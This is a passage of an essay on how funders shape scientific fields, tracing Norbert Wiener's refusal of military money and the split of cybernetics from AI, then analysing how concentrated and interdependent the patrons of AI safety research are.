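The story would explain why the break was so sudden and complete, which a disagreement about funds does not. But it comes largely from Lettvin, one of the injured parties, and the biographers published it more than fifty years after the event. Malapi-Nelson adds that Wiener was severely depressed at the time because publishers kept rejecting his memoirs, so a smaller grievance might have been enough to cause the break.

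The break seems to have been separate from Wiener's refusal. The armed services paid for much of the work at McCulloch's new laboratory, but the complaint about funds, as Alwis describes it, was about how the group used its money, and Wiener had long been working alongside people with military contracts.

Pitts destroyed his thesis. Lettvin said nothing could interest him afterwards, and he drank heavily until his death. The experimental work continued, and Pitts co-wrote the 1959 paper on the frog's eye with three others. Lettvin also remembered that Pitts and McCulloch had begun to diverge at MIT, because McCulloch was more interested in what could be done theoretically with nerve networks, whereas Pitts wanted to analyze how such things were possible at all. The group might therefore have split anyway. Still, Wiener, who had named cybernetics, was no longer speaking to the people at his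 own university who were best placed to develop it. Oliver Selfridge, a younger member of the circle, thought this did the field enormous harm.

Wiener's friendship with von Neumann had already soured. Wiener got von Neumann an offer from MIT, which von Neumann used to persuade Princeton to pay for his computer. Von Neumann then asked for Julian Bigelow, the engineer from the anti-aircraft project, and Wiener agreed. Later, according to Malapi-Nelson, Wiener would snore through von Neumann's talks, and von Neumann would sit in the front row at Wiener's and loudly turn the pages of the *New York Times*. Von Neumann's weapons work may have contributed to the falling-out, but Malapi-Nelson admits there is no proof.

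### McCarthy chooses another name

In 1955, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the Dartmouth meeting partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", as he wrote in the late 1980s. He thought it was a mistake to concentrate on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. He also did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

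McCarthy also wanted a name that stated the goal openly, because he had been disappointed by many of the papers he and Shannon had been collecting for a volume with the deliberately modest title *Automata Studies*. Minsky told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas, but he acknowledged a debt to McCulloch and Pitts. Umpleby reports that after Dartmouth the people studying the brain and the people writing programs had little to do with each other.

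Neither McCarthy nor Minsky gave Wiener's politics as a reason for the split between AI and cybernetics. Triclot argues that the split makes no sense without them, though he calls them only "a part of the story". In his view, Wiener meant cybernetics to be a more democratic science than the one the military was funding. Triclot also attributes the field's breakup to its different research agendas.

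Triclot's argument can plausibly be connected with McCarthy's complaint. Triclot notes that before the end of the war, Wiener was already arguing that digital computers could process any kind of information, not just perform calculations. He then left computing to avoid its military patrons. If he had taken the California post, cybernetics might have had its own digital computer by the early 1950s, and McCarthy could not so easily have dismissed it as a science of analog feedback.

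In this version, which is still speculative, the refusal affected what cyberneticians worked on more than how much money they had. McCarthy wanted to avoid arguing with Wiener. If Wiener had been running a computing laboratory, he would have been much harder to avoid, and McCarthy might have wanted a separate name for his field even more.

### Cybernetics without the Pentagon

Britain had a lively cybernetics movement with very little military money. Malapi-Nelson states that the British government never officially funded the field. The movement centred on the Ratio Club, which the physiologist John Bates founded in 1949. About twenty people, including Ashby, Alan Turing and the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, met in a hospital basement for food, beer and argument.

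The British did a great deal of original work in cybernetics in small groups, evidently without needing a defence agency behind them. Ashby's homeostat, built in 1947, had four connected electrical units. When a disturbance pushed the currents outside their proper range, the machine tried new internal settings at random until it became stable again. Walter's "tortoises", which appeared at the Festival of Britain in 1951, were small robots that wandered about until their batteries ran low and then headed for a light above their charging hutch.

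Attendance at the club still began to fall after 1952. It met four times in 1953, three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, and held a last reunion in 1958. Members lived too far away and had to pay their own fares, and some lost interest because cybernetics had become respectable. These reasons had little to do with Wiener's opinion of the American military, so his refusal is less likely to have been the main reason the American group broke up in the same years.

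But the comparison has serious limits. A dining club, unlike a profession, can end because its members are busy. Several members had learned their electronics in wartime radar work, so the armed services had paid for some of their training. The claim that there was no government money comes from a footnote and needs checking. The comparison also cannot show what generous funding would have achieved, because neither British cybernetics nor Wiener had it. In 1961 Ashby moved to the BCL, which could employ him largely because of Air Force money. His move suggests that a lack of funds did some harm to British cybernetics.

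The Soviet government funded cybernetics generously, partly in the hope of using it to run a planned economy. Kelly wrote that the subject was continuing there as a branch of mathematics when it had declined in America. This gives some support to the view that a committed patron can keep the name in use. But Soviet officials could set up institutes and decide what to call them, so their success does not show that American universities would have kept the name if they had received a few more contracts.

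### Records that would settle it

McCarthy complained that historians of AI had neglected old grant proposals and the memoranda in which agencies explained their decisions. Proposals often state what researchers hoped to do, including hopes they never published. He also recommended consulting old referees' reports and filing requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, Kline (2011) used unpublished archives to study how the Dartmouth meeting came about.

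The best place to start looking for evidence about the refusal would be the ONR and Air Force files on MIT from 1947 to 1964. A letter offering Wiener a laboratory, and his reply, would show how much money he turned down. A memorandum in which an officer rejected someone else's proposal because it sounded like Wiener's work would matter even more, because it would mean his refusal had cost other people money. If historians searched several hundred rejected proposals and found no such remark, the first step of the causal claim would be very weak.

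Testing Cariani's claim requires a different search, through the rejected proposals on neural networks and self-organizing systems from about 1962 to 1970. These should show who reviewed them and what the reviewers wanted to fund instead. Cariani would be largely right if AI researchers recommended rejection and the agency then gave the same money to AI, but largely wrong if most of the rejections came from officers who wanted something more military.

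To help test whether money could have held cybernetics together, historians could follow the doctoral students of McCulloch, von Foerster and Wiener into their first jobs and compare them with students from ARPA's AI centres. If many left cybernetics when a grant ended, money mattered a great deal. If they left while their laboratories were still well funded, the shortage of departments willing to hire them would be the better explanation.

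## How a founder's choice of patrons can shape a field

Even if historians found a letter offering Wiener a laboratory, they would still have to work out what his refusal cost everyone else. A founder effect is a lasting influence on a field that comes from choices its founder made while it was small. The term comes from biology, where a few animals that colonize an island can pass their own peculiarities on to the whole later population. A founder's choice of patrons could have such an effect by four routes:

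1. The field loses or gains the money the founder would have brought in.
2. That money would have paid for students and posts.
3. Followers copy the founder's attitude to a patron.
4. The patron the founder does accept favours some problems over others.

Some of these effects can help a field while others harm it. A founder who turns down Navy funding might deprive the field of a laboratory but also spare it ten years of work on radar. Historians also need different evidence for each effect, so they can learn little from a missing grant about whether anyone followed the founder's example.

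### Money, and who replaces it

In a hypothetical field with $5 million a year in expected funding, the founder would raise 20 per cent, or $1 million. If the founder refuses that money and others in the field replace half of it from other sources, the field has $4.5 million, a loss of 10 per cent. The proportional loss is the founder's share multiplied by the fraction of it that nobody replaces, here 0.2 × 0.5.

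Letters of offer and abandoned proposals would help establish the founder's share. The fraction of refused money that was replaced is harder to find because it requires accounts for the whole field. If the Navy gives the refused million to a colleague working on the same subject, the field loses no funding, even though the founder loses a laboratory.

Some of the best evidence on replacement comes from scientists who died while still doing research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 such scientists, all eminent in the life sciences, who died between 1975 and 2003. They used an algorithm that matches papers by wording and subject headings to identify the small subfields each scientist had worked in, which typically had about 60 papers at the time of the death. They then compared these 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar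 ones in which the eminent scientist was still alive.

Papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The co-authors also received an estimated 23 per cent fewer grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while the others received about 12 per cent more. The total number of grants rose by about 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

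On average, then, funding for the subfields did not fall, but it went to different people. Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing on the subject before. They drew on other literature, and some of their work was very good. The number of their papers among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent.

This looks a little like what happened to cybernetics, whose ideas did well in other departments while the founders' own circle shrank. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences. When a subfield of 60 papers sits inside a large, well-funded science, many researchers in neighbouring fields can move into it, and the same agency can still fund them. A new field has fewer researchers nearby and may have no regular funder, so its founder's funding is probably harder to replace.

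### Students and posts

Losing money for students can affect a field for longer than losing money for equipment, and the loss grows if the shortage continues. If a hypothetical field trains 10 per cent fewer people in one academic generation, and each of them trains the usual number, the field stays 10 per cent smaller. If this happens for three generations in a row, the field ends up at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the size it would have been.

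Lists of doctoral students and their first jobs would show whether this happened. It would be especially useful to know who paid the salaries and whether the university kept funding a post after its grant ended.

There is good evidence, though from patents, that early funding can have very long-lasting effects. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected the records of all 2,254 research contracts that Vannevar Bush's wartime office made with 461 firms and universities. They divided American invention into clusters, each covering one type of technology in one county, and calculated what share of each cluster's patents in the 1940s the office had funded. Clusters with high and low shares had grown at similar rates before the war, but a cluster with twice the share of another had about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960, relative to pre-war levels, and 30 per cent more by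 1970.

Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, is an extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back almost to their pre-war level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

Continued government funding does not seem to explain the growth. Gross and Sampat compared clusters that had a lot of federally funded invention after the war with clusters that had little or none, and found similar effects in both. The growth also did not come mainly from the wartime contractors or from patents that cited wartime inventions. Other firms moved in, new ones started, and invention spread beyond the one company that had often dominated a cluster. Gross and Sampat think people and firms working on the same technology benefited from being near each other.

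The effect appeared only in the 5 per cent of counties that had been the most inventive before the war, where the money added to existing strength, so it does not show that any early grant will start a field. Bush's office also chose its contractors for their ability. The similar growth before the war is reassuring, but it cannot fully replace random selection. Some of the measured gap may come from invention moving out of the less favoured places, in which case the country gained less than the favoured clusters did.

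The result for universities also makes the study somewhat harder to apply to cybernetics. Gross and Sampat found no effect on the number of doctorates, though they could only measure it by county and in broad fields such as the physical sciences, and might have missed a rise in electrical engineering. They show that a few years of heavy spending can change what a place does for decades, but the lasting change they found was mostly in firms, and cybernetics, unlike operations research, had very few firms to carry it on.

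Money for posts can also make a field more dependent on its funders. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, Mike Lauer, who ran the agency's outside research funding until 2025, discusses how rising budgets led universities to put up buildings, train students and create posts that later budgets could not support. Many of these posts run on "soft money", which means researchers must win grants to cover their salaries. The NIH once funded 60 per cent of the applications it received and now funds about 10 per cent. A founder who brings in a lot of grant money but no permanent jobs may therefore leave the next generation struggling to fund their own posts.

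### The example set for followers

Historians could check whether an example like Wiener's had any effect by looking for scientists who gave the founder's reasons when they turned down military money. A better test would compare the founder's close collaborators with otherwise similar people in the same department. If both groups took military money equally often, the example had very little effect.

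Even that test has a problem, because people choose whom to work with. A student who already disliked the military might have gone to Wiener for that reason, and would have refused the money without his influence. In Wiener's case there is little effect to explain, because other cyberneticians freely took military money.

A founder can also influence newcomers just by being famous. Azoulay and colleagues asked whether their stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants and journals. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals, so this cannot have been common. But outsiders' papers increased by about 18 per cent after the death of a star with above-median NIH funding, and by only about 1 per cent after the death of one with less. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge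 a dominant figure.

John McCarthy's wish to avoid Wiener, which helped give artificial intelligence its name, is a good example of this reluctance. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that Wiener may have been prominent enough to put newcomers off while bringing in very little money for those who stayed.

A star's collaborators may have a similar effect after the star is gone. Outsiders' papers increased by about 19 per cent in subfields where the collaborators held a small share of the NIH money, and by 9 per cent where they held a large share. This is a correlation and both estimates are imprecise, so it is at most a hint that a founder's circle can keep others out by holding most of the grants.

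### The problems a patron favours

Patrons can usually change what scientists study without ordering anyone to switch subjects. They can choose among proposals, as the Defense Department did at Stanford, or announce a topic and wait for scientists to apply. The economist Kyle Myers studied the second method in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). He looked at which scientists responded to the NIH's requests for applications, in which the agency names a subject and sets aside money for research on it.

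Scientists mostly responded to a funder's request when its subject was close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the request affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also attracted more applicants, but the amount mattered far less than similarity.

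In the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reports that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation, a difference Myers calls qualitatively small. Those figures imply that the scientist would otherwise have had about $330,000 a year. Myers also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the cost.

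If it costs this much to get established scientists to change subject, a patron will have more influence if it chooses people who already want to do what it needs, and pays to train newcomers who have not settled on a subject. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, could support Wiener's move towards physiology with a small grant because he and Arturo Rosenblueth were already working together. The high cost of redirecting established scientists would also support the idea that patrons matter most when a field is young.

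The scientists Myers studied could usually apply for an ordinary NIH grant on a subject of their own choosing, but a scientist with only one possible patron may lose all funding by staying with the old subject. It should therefore take less money to get scientists to change subjects where there are fewer patrons. A historian could check this by following the same people across a change of patron. If they changed subjects soon afterward, and colleagues with other funding did not, the patron probably influenced the change.

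### Molecular biology under the Rockefeller Foundation

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology shows that a private patron could help build a major field without defence money. Warren Weaver, who directed this support, later supervised Wiener's wartime project.

The Rockefeller Foundation hired Weaver in 1932, after spending more than a decade on university grants and fellowships in physics and chemistry. He wanted to apply the methods of these sciences "to the problems of living matter", as the Foundation quotes him. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his programme in experimental biology ran from 1933 to 1951. In 1938 he described the work it had been supporting as "molecular biology", and scientists quickly took up the term. Unlike cybernetics, which Wiener named himself, molecular biology got its name from an officer of its patron.

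A civilian patron can evidently steer a field as firmly as a military one. Weaver's grants covered a wide range of subjects. Philanthropy Roundtable lists Boris Ephrussi's research on how embryos develop, along with work on photosynthesis, vitamins and the effects of radiation on cancers. But Weaver clearly preferred biology that used the tools of physics and chemistry, so a naturalist who wanted to watch birds would have had to find another funder.

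CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* describes a dispute among historians over whether Weaver and the Rockefeller Foundation have received too much credit, and whether their policies gave a few people too much power and neglected promising research. Some of the scientists Weaver funded would no doubt have done similar work without him, so measuring his influence would require comparing them with equally good applicants he turned down. The Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* would be a natural starting point for studying the funding, as it contains Weaver's own history of the programme, with a chapter on its finances.

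Weaver moved much of the Foundation's money to agricultural research in the early 1950s, when, as *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* points out, molecular biology was just beginning to flourish with the discovery of the structure of DNA. The field continued without its early patron. Philanthropy Roundtable explains that industry and public research were already pursuing the same work by 1951. The BCL, by contrast, lost its Air Force funding when nobody else wanted to pay for its work.

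Molecular biology had some advantages that did not come from Weaver. It was close to medicine, which governments and drug companies had good reasons to support, and it started before the armed services had become large patrons of university science. Its success makes it hard to argue that a new field needed defence money, but a cyberneticist looking for a laboratory in 1950 had fewer alternatives. The foundation most likely to help was about to put its money into rice research, and the work required electronics and later computers, for which the services were the main customers.

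### Counting patrons

Molecular biology survived the loss of a large patron, but relying on one is still risky. *Nonneutralities in Science Funding* argues that a few large funders put different pressures on science than many scattered funders with their own agendas do. Fields are easier to compare with a measure of how concentrated their funding is.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Suppose a field has four patrons, who provide 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of its money. The sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.42. Dividing 1 by this figure gives about 2.4, so the field is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal patrons. If the largest patron leaves and nobody replaces it, the field has 40 per cent of its money left.

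The index improves when this happens, even though the budget is much smaller. The three remaining patrons now provide 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the funding, so the sum of squares falls to 0.375, equivalent to 2.7 equal patrons. Anyone who looked only at the index would think the field had become safer, so it needs to appear alongside the total budget.

A more serious problem is that the index treats every patron as independent. Suppose a field has four patrons with equal shares, each with a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. The chance that the field loses all its funding that year is one in 10,000 if the patrons decide separately, but one in ten if they all depend on the same vote in a legislature. In both cases the index is 0.25 and the field can expect to lose 10 per cent of its money on average.

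The Army, the Navy and the Air Force jointly funded MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, but having three patrons did not protect it from the Mansfield Amendment, which applied to all three services at once. The BCL had a similar weakness on a smaller scale, because it held many grants but relied on two sympathetic officials for most of its Air Force money.

The American funding cuts of 2025 affected civilian science in the same way. IFP's *American science should take a lot more risks*, an opinion piece from the time, describes steep cuts to biomedical funding and upheaval at the National Science Foundation. The NIH had announced a 15 per cent cap on what it paid universities for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. If the courts allowed it, the cap would take about $4 billion a year from biomedical research. Some universities froze hiring. The same administration was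 in charge of both agencies, so a laboratory with grants from each did not have two independent patrons.

The scientific effects of cuts this large take years to appear, so a study that Clancy describes in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* looked backwards. It used 27 years of awards to identify the grants that a 40 per cent smaller agency might not have made, and found 14 drugs whose patents acknowledge such grants. This is a useful estimate of what a permanently smaller NIH would have missed, but it probably understates the harm from a sudden cut, which can also end experiments halfway through and put trained people out of work.

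Patrons that share a fortune cause the same problem as patrons that share politicians. Suppose the patrons with 60 and 20 per cent in the invented field are foundations with separate offices, staff and application forms, but both got their money from one family's shares in one company. If the company fails, the field loses 80 per cent of its money. Counting the two foundations as one patron raises the index from 0.42 to 0.66, equivalent to about 1.5 equal patrons.

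Which patrons should be grouped together depends on the danger. A stock-market crash could hurt both foundations and leave a government agency alone, while a hostile legislature could do the reverse. A scandal in the field might drive all of them away. It is therefore better to calculate the loss separately for each plausible event by asking which patrons could still pay.

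## What the case says about who pays for AI safety research

A few private fortunes pay for most AI safety research outside the AI companies. This research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and several of the fortunes include shares in the companies that build those systems. In October 2025, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, admitted that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving the next month. Transformer, a news site about AI, discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder.

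### What the estimates count

Coefficient Giving mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million. These figures cover technical research, security and field-building (training people and setting up organizations).

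A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. If Coefficient counts such grants in full when it approves them, researchers will receive well under $1 billion in 2026.

Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated fact-checking page, repeats an outside estimate that puts Coefficient's 2024 funding at only $28 million, a sixth of Coefficient's own figure. The estimate covered recorded grants for technical research and left out the other two categories. By that estimate, 68 per cent of the money, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, leaving about $9 million for other technical research.

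The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main patrons outside government. Its largest entries are:

| Patron | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Rich donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250M | A large stake in OpenAI |
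| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |

Many of these numbers are guesses. The bulletin reached Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate based on the $130 million it had already granted, and its programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Some money is counted twice because one patron gives through another. Tallinn's entry is firmer, since Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million for that year. The fund expects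 to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

If the bulletin's figures are accurate, Coefficient accounts for a little under three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 and about 56 per cent in 2026. On the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equal-sized funders in 2025 and between two and three in 2026.

Governments contribute much less to outside researchers. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started a grant programme, the Alignment Project. Alignment means getting an AI system to follow human intentions. The programme has announced its first 60 grants and has £27 million in total, though this is not all public money, because its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The institute pays its own researchers separately.

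None of these figures includes the AI companies' own safety teams, which may well spend more than any outside funder. As a made-up example, a company with 300 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $300 million, nearly as much as Coefficient committed in 2025. Actual spending also appears to be large. When Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* described the grant as only bringing the kind of work Resolution does closer to an even footing with the leading companies.

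It would also be hard to decide which employees to count, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to count and much smaller. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint fund in late 2023 that has a little over $10 million, some of it from Tallinn and other philanthropists.

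### The patron that failed in 2022

AI safety has already lost a large funder. In early 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, started the Future Fund. It quickly became one of the field's main sources of grants. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

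Groups that had counted on promised grants did not get them, and some that had already received money faced demands to return it. In a bankruptcy, the people winding up a company can try to recover recent payments so that they can repay its creditors. Suppose a research group had received $1 million, spent $600,000 of it and expected another $1 million the next year. It would lose the second million and might also owe more than the $400,000 it had left. The Air Force stopped paying the BCL but did not ask for its money back.

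Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost Future Fund grants and replaced some of that funding. This helped the groups but made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Cameron Meyer Shorb runs a charity for wild animals in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. He told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In AI safety, they have only partly been able to act on this. The research group FAR.AI got more than $30 million in commitments from several patrons in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Resolution, which has more than five times as much, is starting with Coefficient as its only funder.

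### What Anthropic's flotation could add

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

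The pledge's value depends on the share price. Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, and Sataua (2026) gave the October figure in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The pledge was worth roughly $118 billion on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64, which Canelakes puts at about 5.6 per cent above the offer price.

Two other sums are more likely to reach charities. Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion.

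Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over twenty years and sent a tenth of it to safety research, the field would get $560 million a year, more than half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If they sent a hundredth, the field would get $56 million a year, and the founders would be mid-sized funders.

Anthropic's recent gifts are little help in choosing between these guesses. It has promised $200 million for work on AI and jobs, $150 million for a fellowship programme at non-profits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, but that money is for policy and public education (Anthropic, 2026).

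Little of the founders' money can be available soon, because they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until the spring of 2027.

Coefficient is already expanding in anticipation of new donors. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years. That is reasonable if the donors appear, but otherwise the field could be left with positions it cannot pay for, as Mike Lauer described at the National Institutes of Health. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Resolution is hiring with only one funder.

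Funders may run short of good projects before they run short of money. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal from a platform that lets individuals make grants with other people's money, reports a lack of good opportunities. Its best example of a small grant is $143,000 in 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Coefficient, by contrast, says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. On either account, doubling the budget would not quickly double the research.

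### Are the patrons independent of one another?

A crash in AI shares would hit most of the listed patrons at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and made his first fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is also a large AI developer. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round. Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation alone account for about 70 per cent of the 2026 funding forecast in the bulletin. They could keep paying from other assets for a while, but the hoped-for donations from Anthropic's staff would shrink just when the field needed replacement funding.

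Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned shares could not be clawed back as donations were after FTX collapsed. Grantees would therefore avoid the worst problem of 2022, but a laboratory could still lose funding if its patron became much poorer.

A government that turned against AI safety research would be less dangerous to the field than the Mansfield Amendment was to the BCL, because private donors could keep funding it. A scandal in effective altruism would be more dangerous than the amendment was, because many of the field's donors, grant-makers and researchers know one another through that movement, and some could leave together.

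Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it, according to a spokesperson quoted in the *New York Times* and cited by Pollard. That removes the simplest motive for favouring Anthropic, although the non-profit will still have more to spend if the company does well. Personal ties also remain, since Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

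Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, denies that any of this makes it an arm of the company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith (2026) in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

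Elmore's accusation is hard to judge from one rejection. Coefficient turns down many proposals, including good ones, and might think that protests do not work. Elmore would have a strong case if Coefficient's files showed that it regularly rejected proposals to slow AI down while funding weaker ones that suited the companies. Historians of cybernetics have the same difficulty with rejected grant applications, and funders' files would help them too.

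Tallinn's giving counts against the simplest version of the charge. He has a stake in Anthropic, yet his stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which could all make AI companies less profitable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the people who advised on his 2025 grants. They included the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, as well as Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to build more powerful AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), Mowshowitz called the company frustrating and its safety culture still inadequate, though he praised some of its bold stands.

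*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes a subtler argument than Elmore's. It concedes that Anthropic's employees have varied opinions and that some may fund the company's critics. But they share colleagues, advisers, information and a financial interest, so their separate gifts could still favour research that lets the company carry on. The Defense Department's selection worked this way at Stanford, where nobody had to give an order. The post describes its claim as testable, and the first few years of employee donations should provide the evidence.

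### For and against company money

The argument for working with the companies starts from the premise that they have the dangerous systems. Karnofsky favours measures that get companies to do "more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". On this view, a researcher at Anthropic can change how it trains or tests a model, while an outsider can only recommend changes. Anthropic also maintains that a careful company can succeed commercially and so push its competitors to compete on safety.

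Company employees may also be good at choosing research to fund. Manifund reports that many of its best grant-makers have worked at AI companies. They had good judgement about research but, until recently, little money of their own. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if company employees used their new wealth to improve their own industry, because they know it well.

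Wenar is less confident about companies paying the people who are supposed to hold them to account. He thinks such people will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless there are ways to hold the whole industry accountable. For this reason, the evaluation group METR has a policy of taking no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies.

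METR's policy works only as long as other donors will pay, and the flotation will make it harder to trace where their money comes from. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. If Anthropic employees contribute to one of these funds and Coefficient then supports an evaluator, the evaluator has indirectly taken company money. To prevent this, a donation policy would need to cover a funder's own donors, but few funders publish a full list.

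Others object to helping the companies at all. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, and on the day the company went public he spoke to more than a hundred protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful AI systems without human direction. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had signed a statement criticizing Anthropic for warning about that technology while racing to build it, according to its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

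Adler and Coxon get some of their authority from having worked inside the companies. This counts against the view that safety researchers should never take such jobs, and also against the idea that taking one makes a researcher permanently loyal. Coxon's case is stronger evidence than most on the second point, since leaving Anthropic just before it went public might have been expensive.

Coefficient takes a position between these two. It thinks many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to pay them to do so. This gives researchers who want to leave somewhere to go, but it also moves them from one concentrated source of money to another.

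### A small field with few patrons

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is AI safety's closest small-scale parallel to cybernetics. It did theoretical work, had no product to sell and depended on a few donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name. He originally meant to build an advanced AI, but within a few years he decided that its danger was the more urgent problem. From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematics, including how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

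Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about this research. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's work on probability. In 2020 it awarded another $7.7 million over two years. MIRI also received cryptocurrency, including a gift of about $15.6 million from an anonymous supporter in 2021.

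MIRI's changes of direction do not closely follow this money. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help others build dangerous systems. Two years later it reported too little progress on the research it had begun in 2017 and started looking for something else. Its income was healthy when it made both decisions. By 2024 it had put public communication and policy first, and most of its remaining work aimed to persuade governments to stop the race. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book making that case in September 2025. A few months later the institute held its first public fundraiser in six years.

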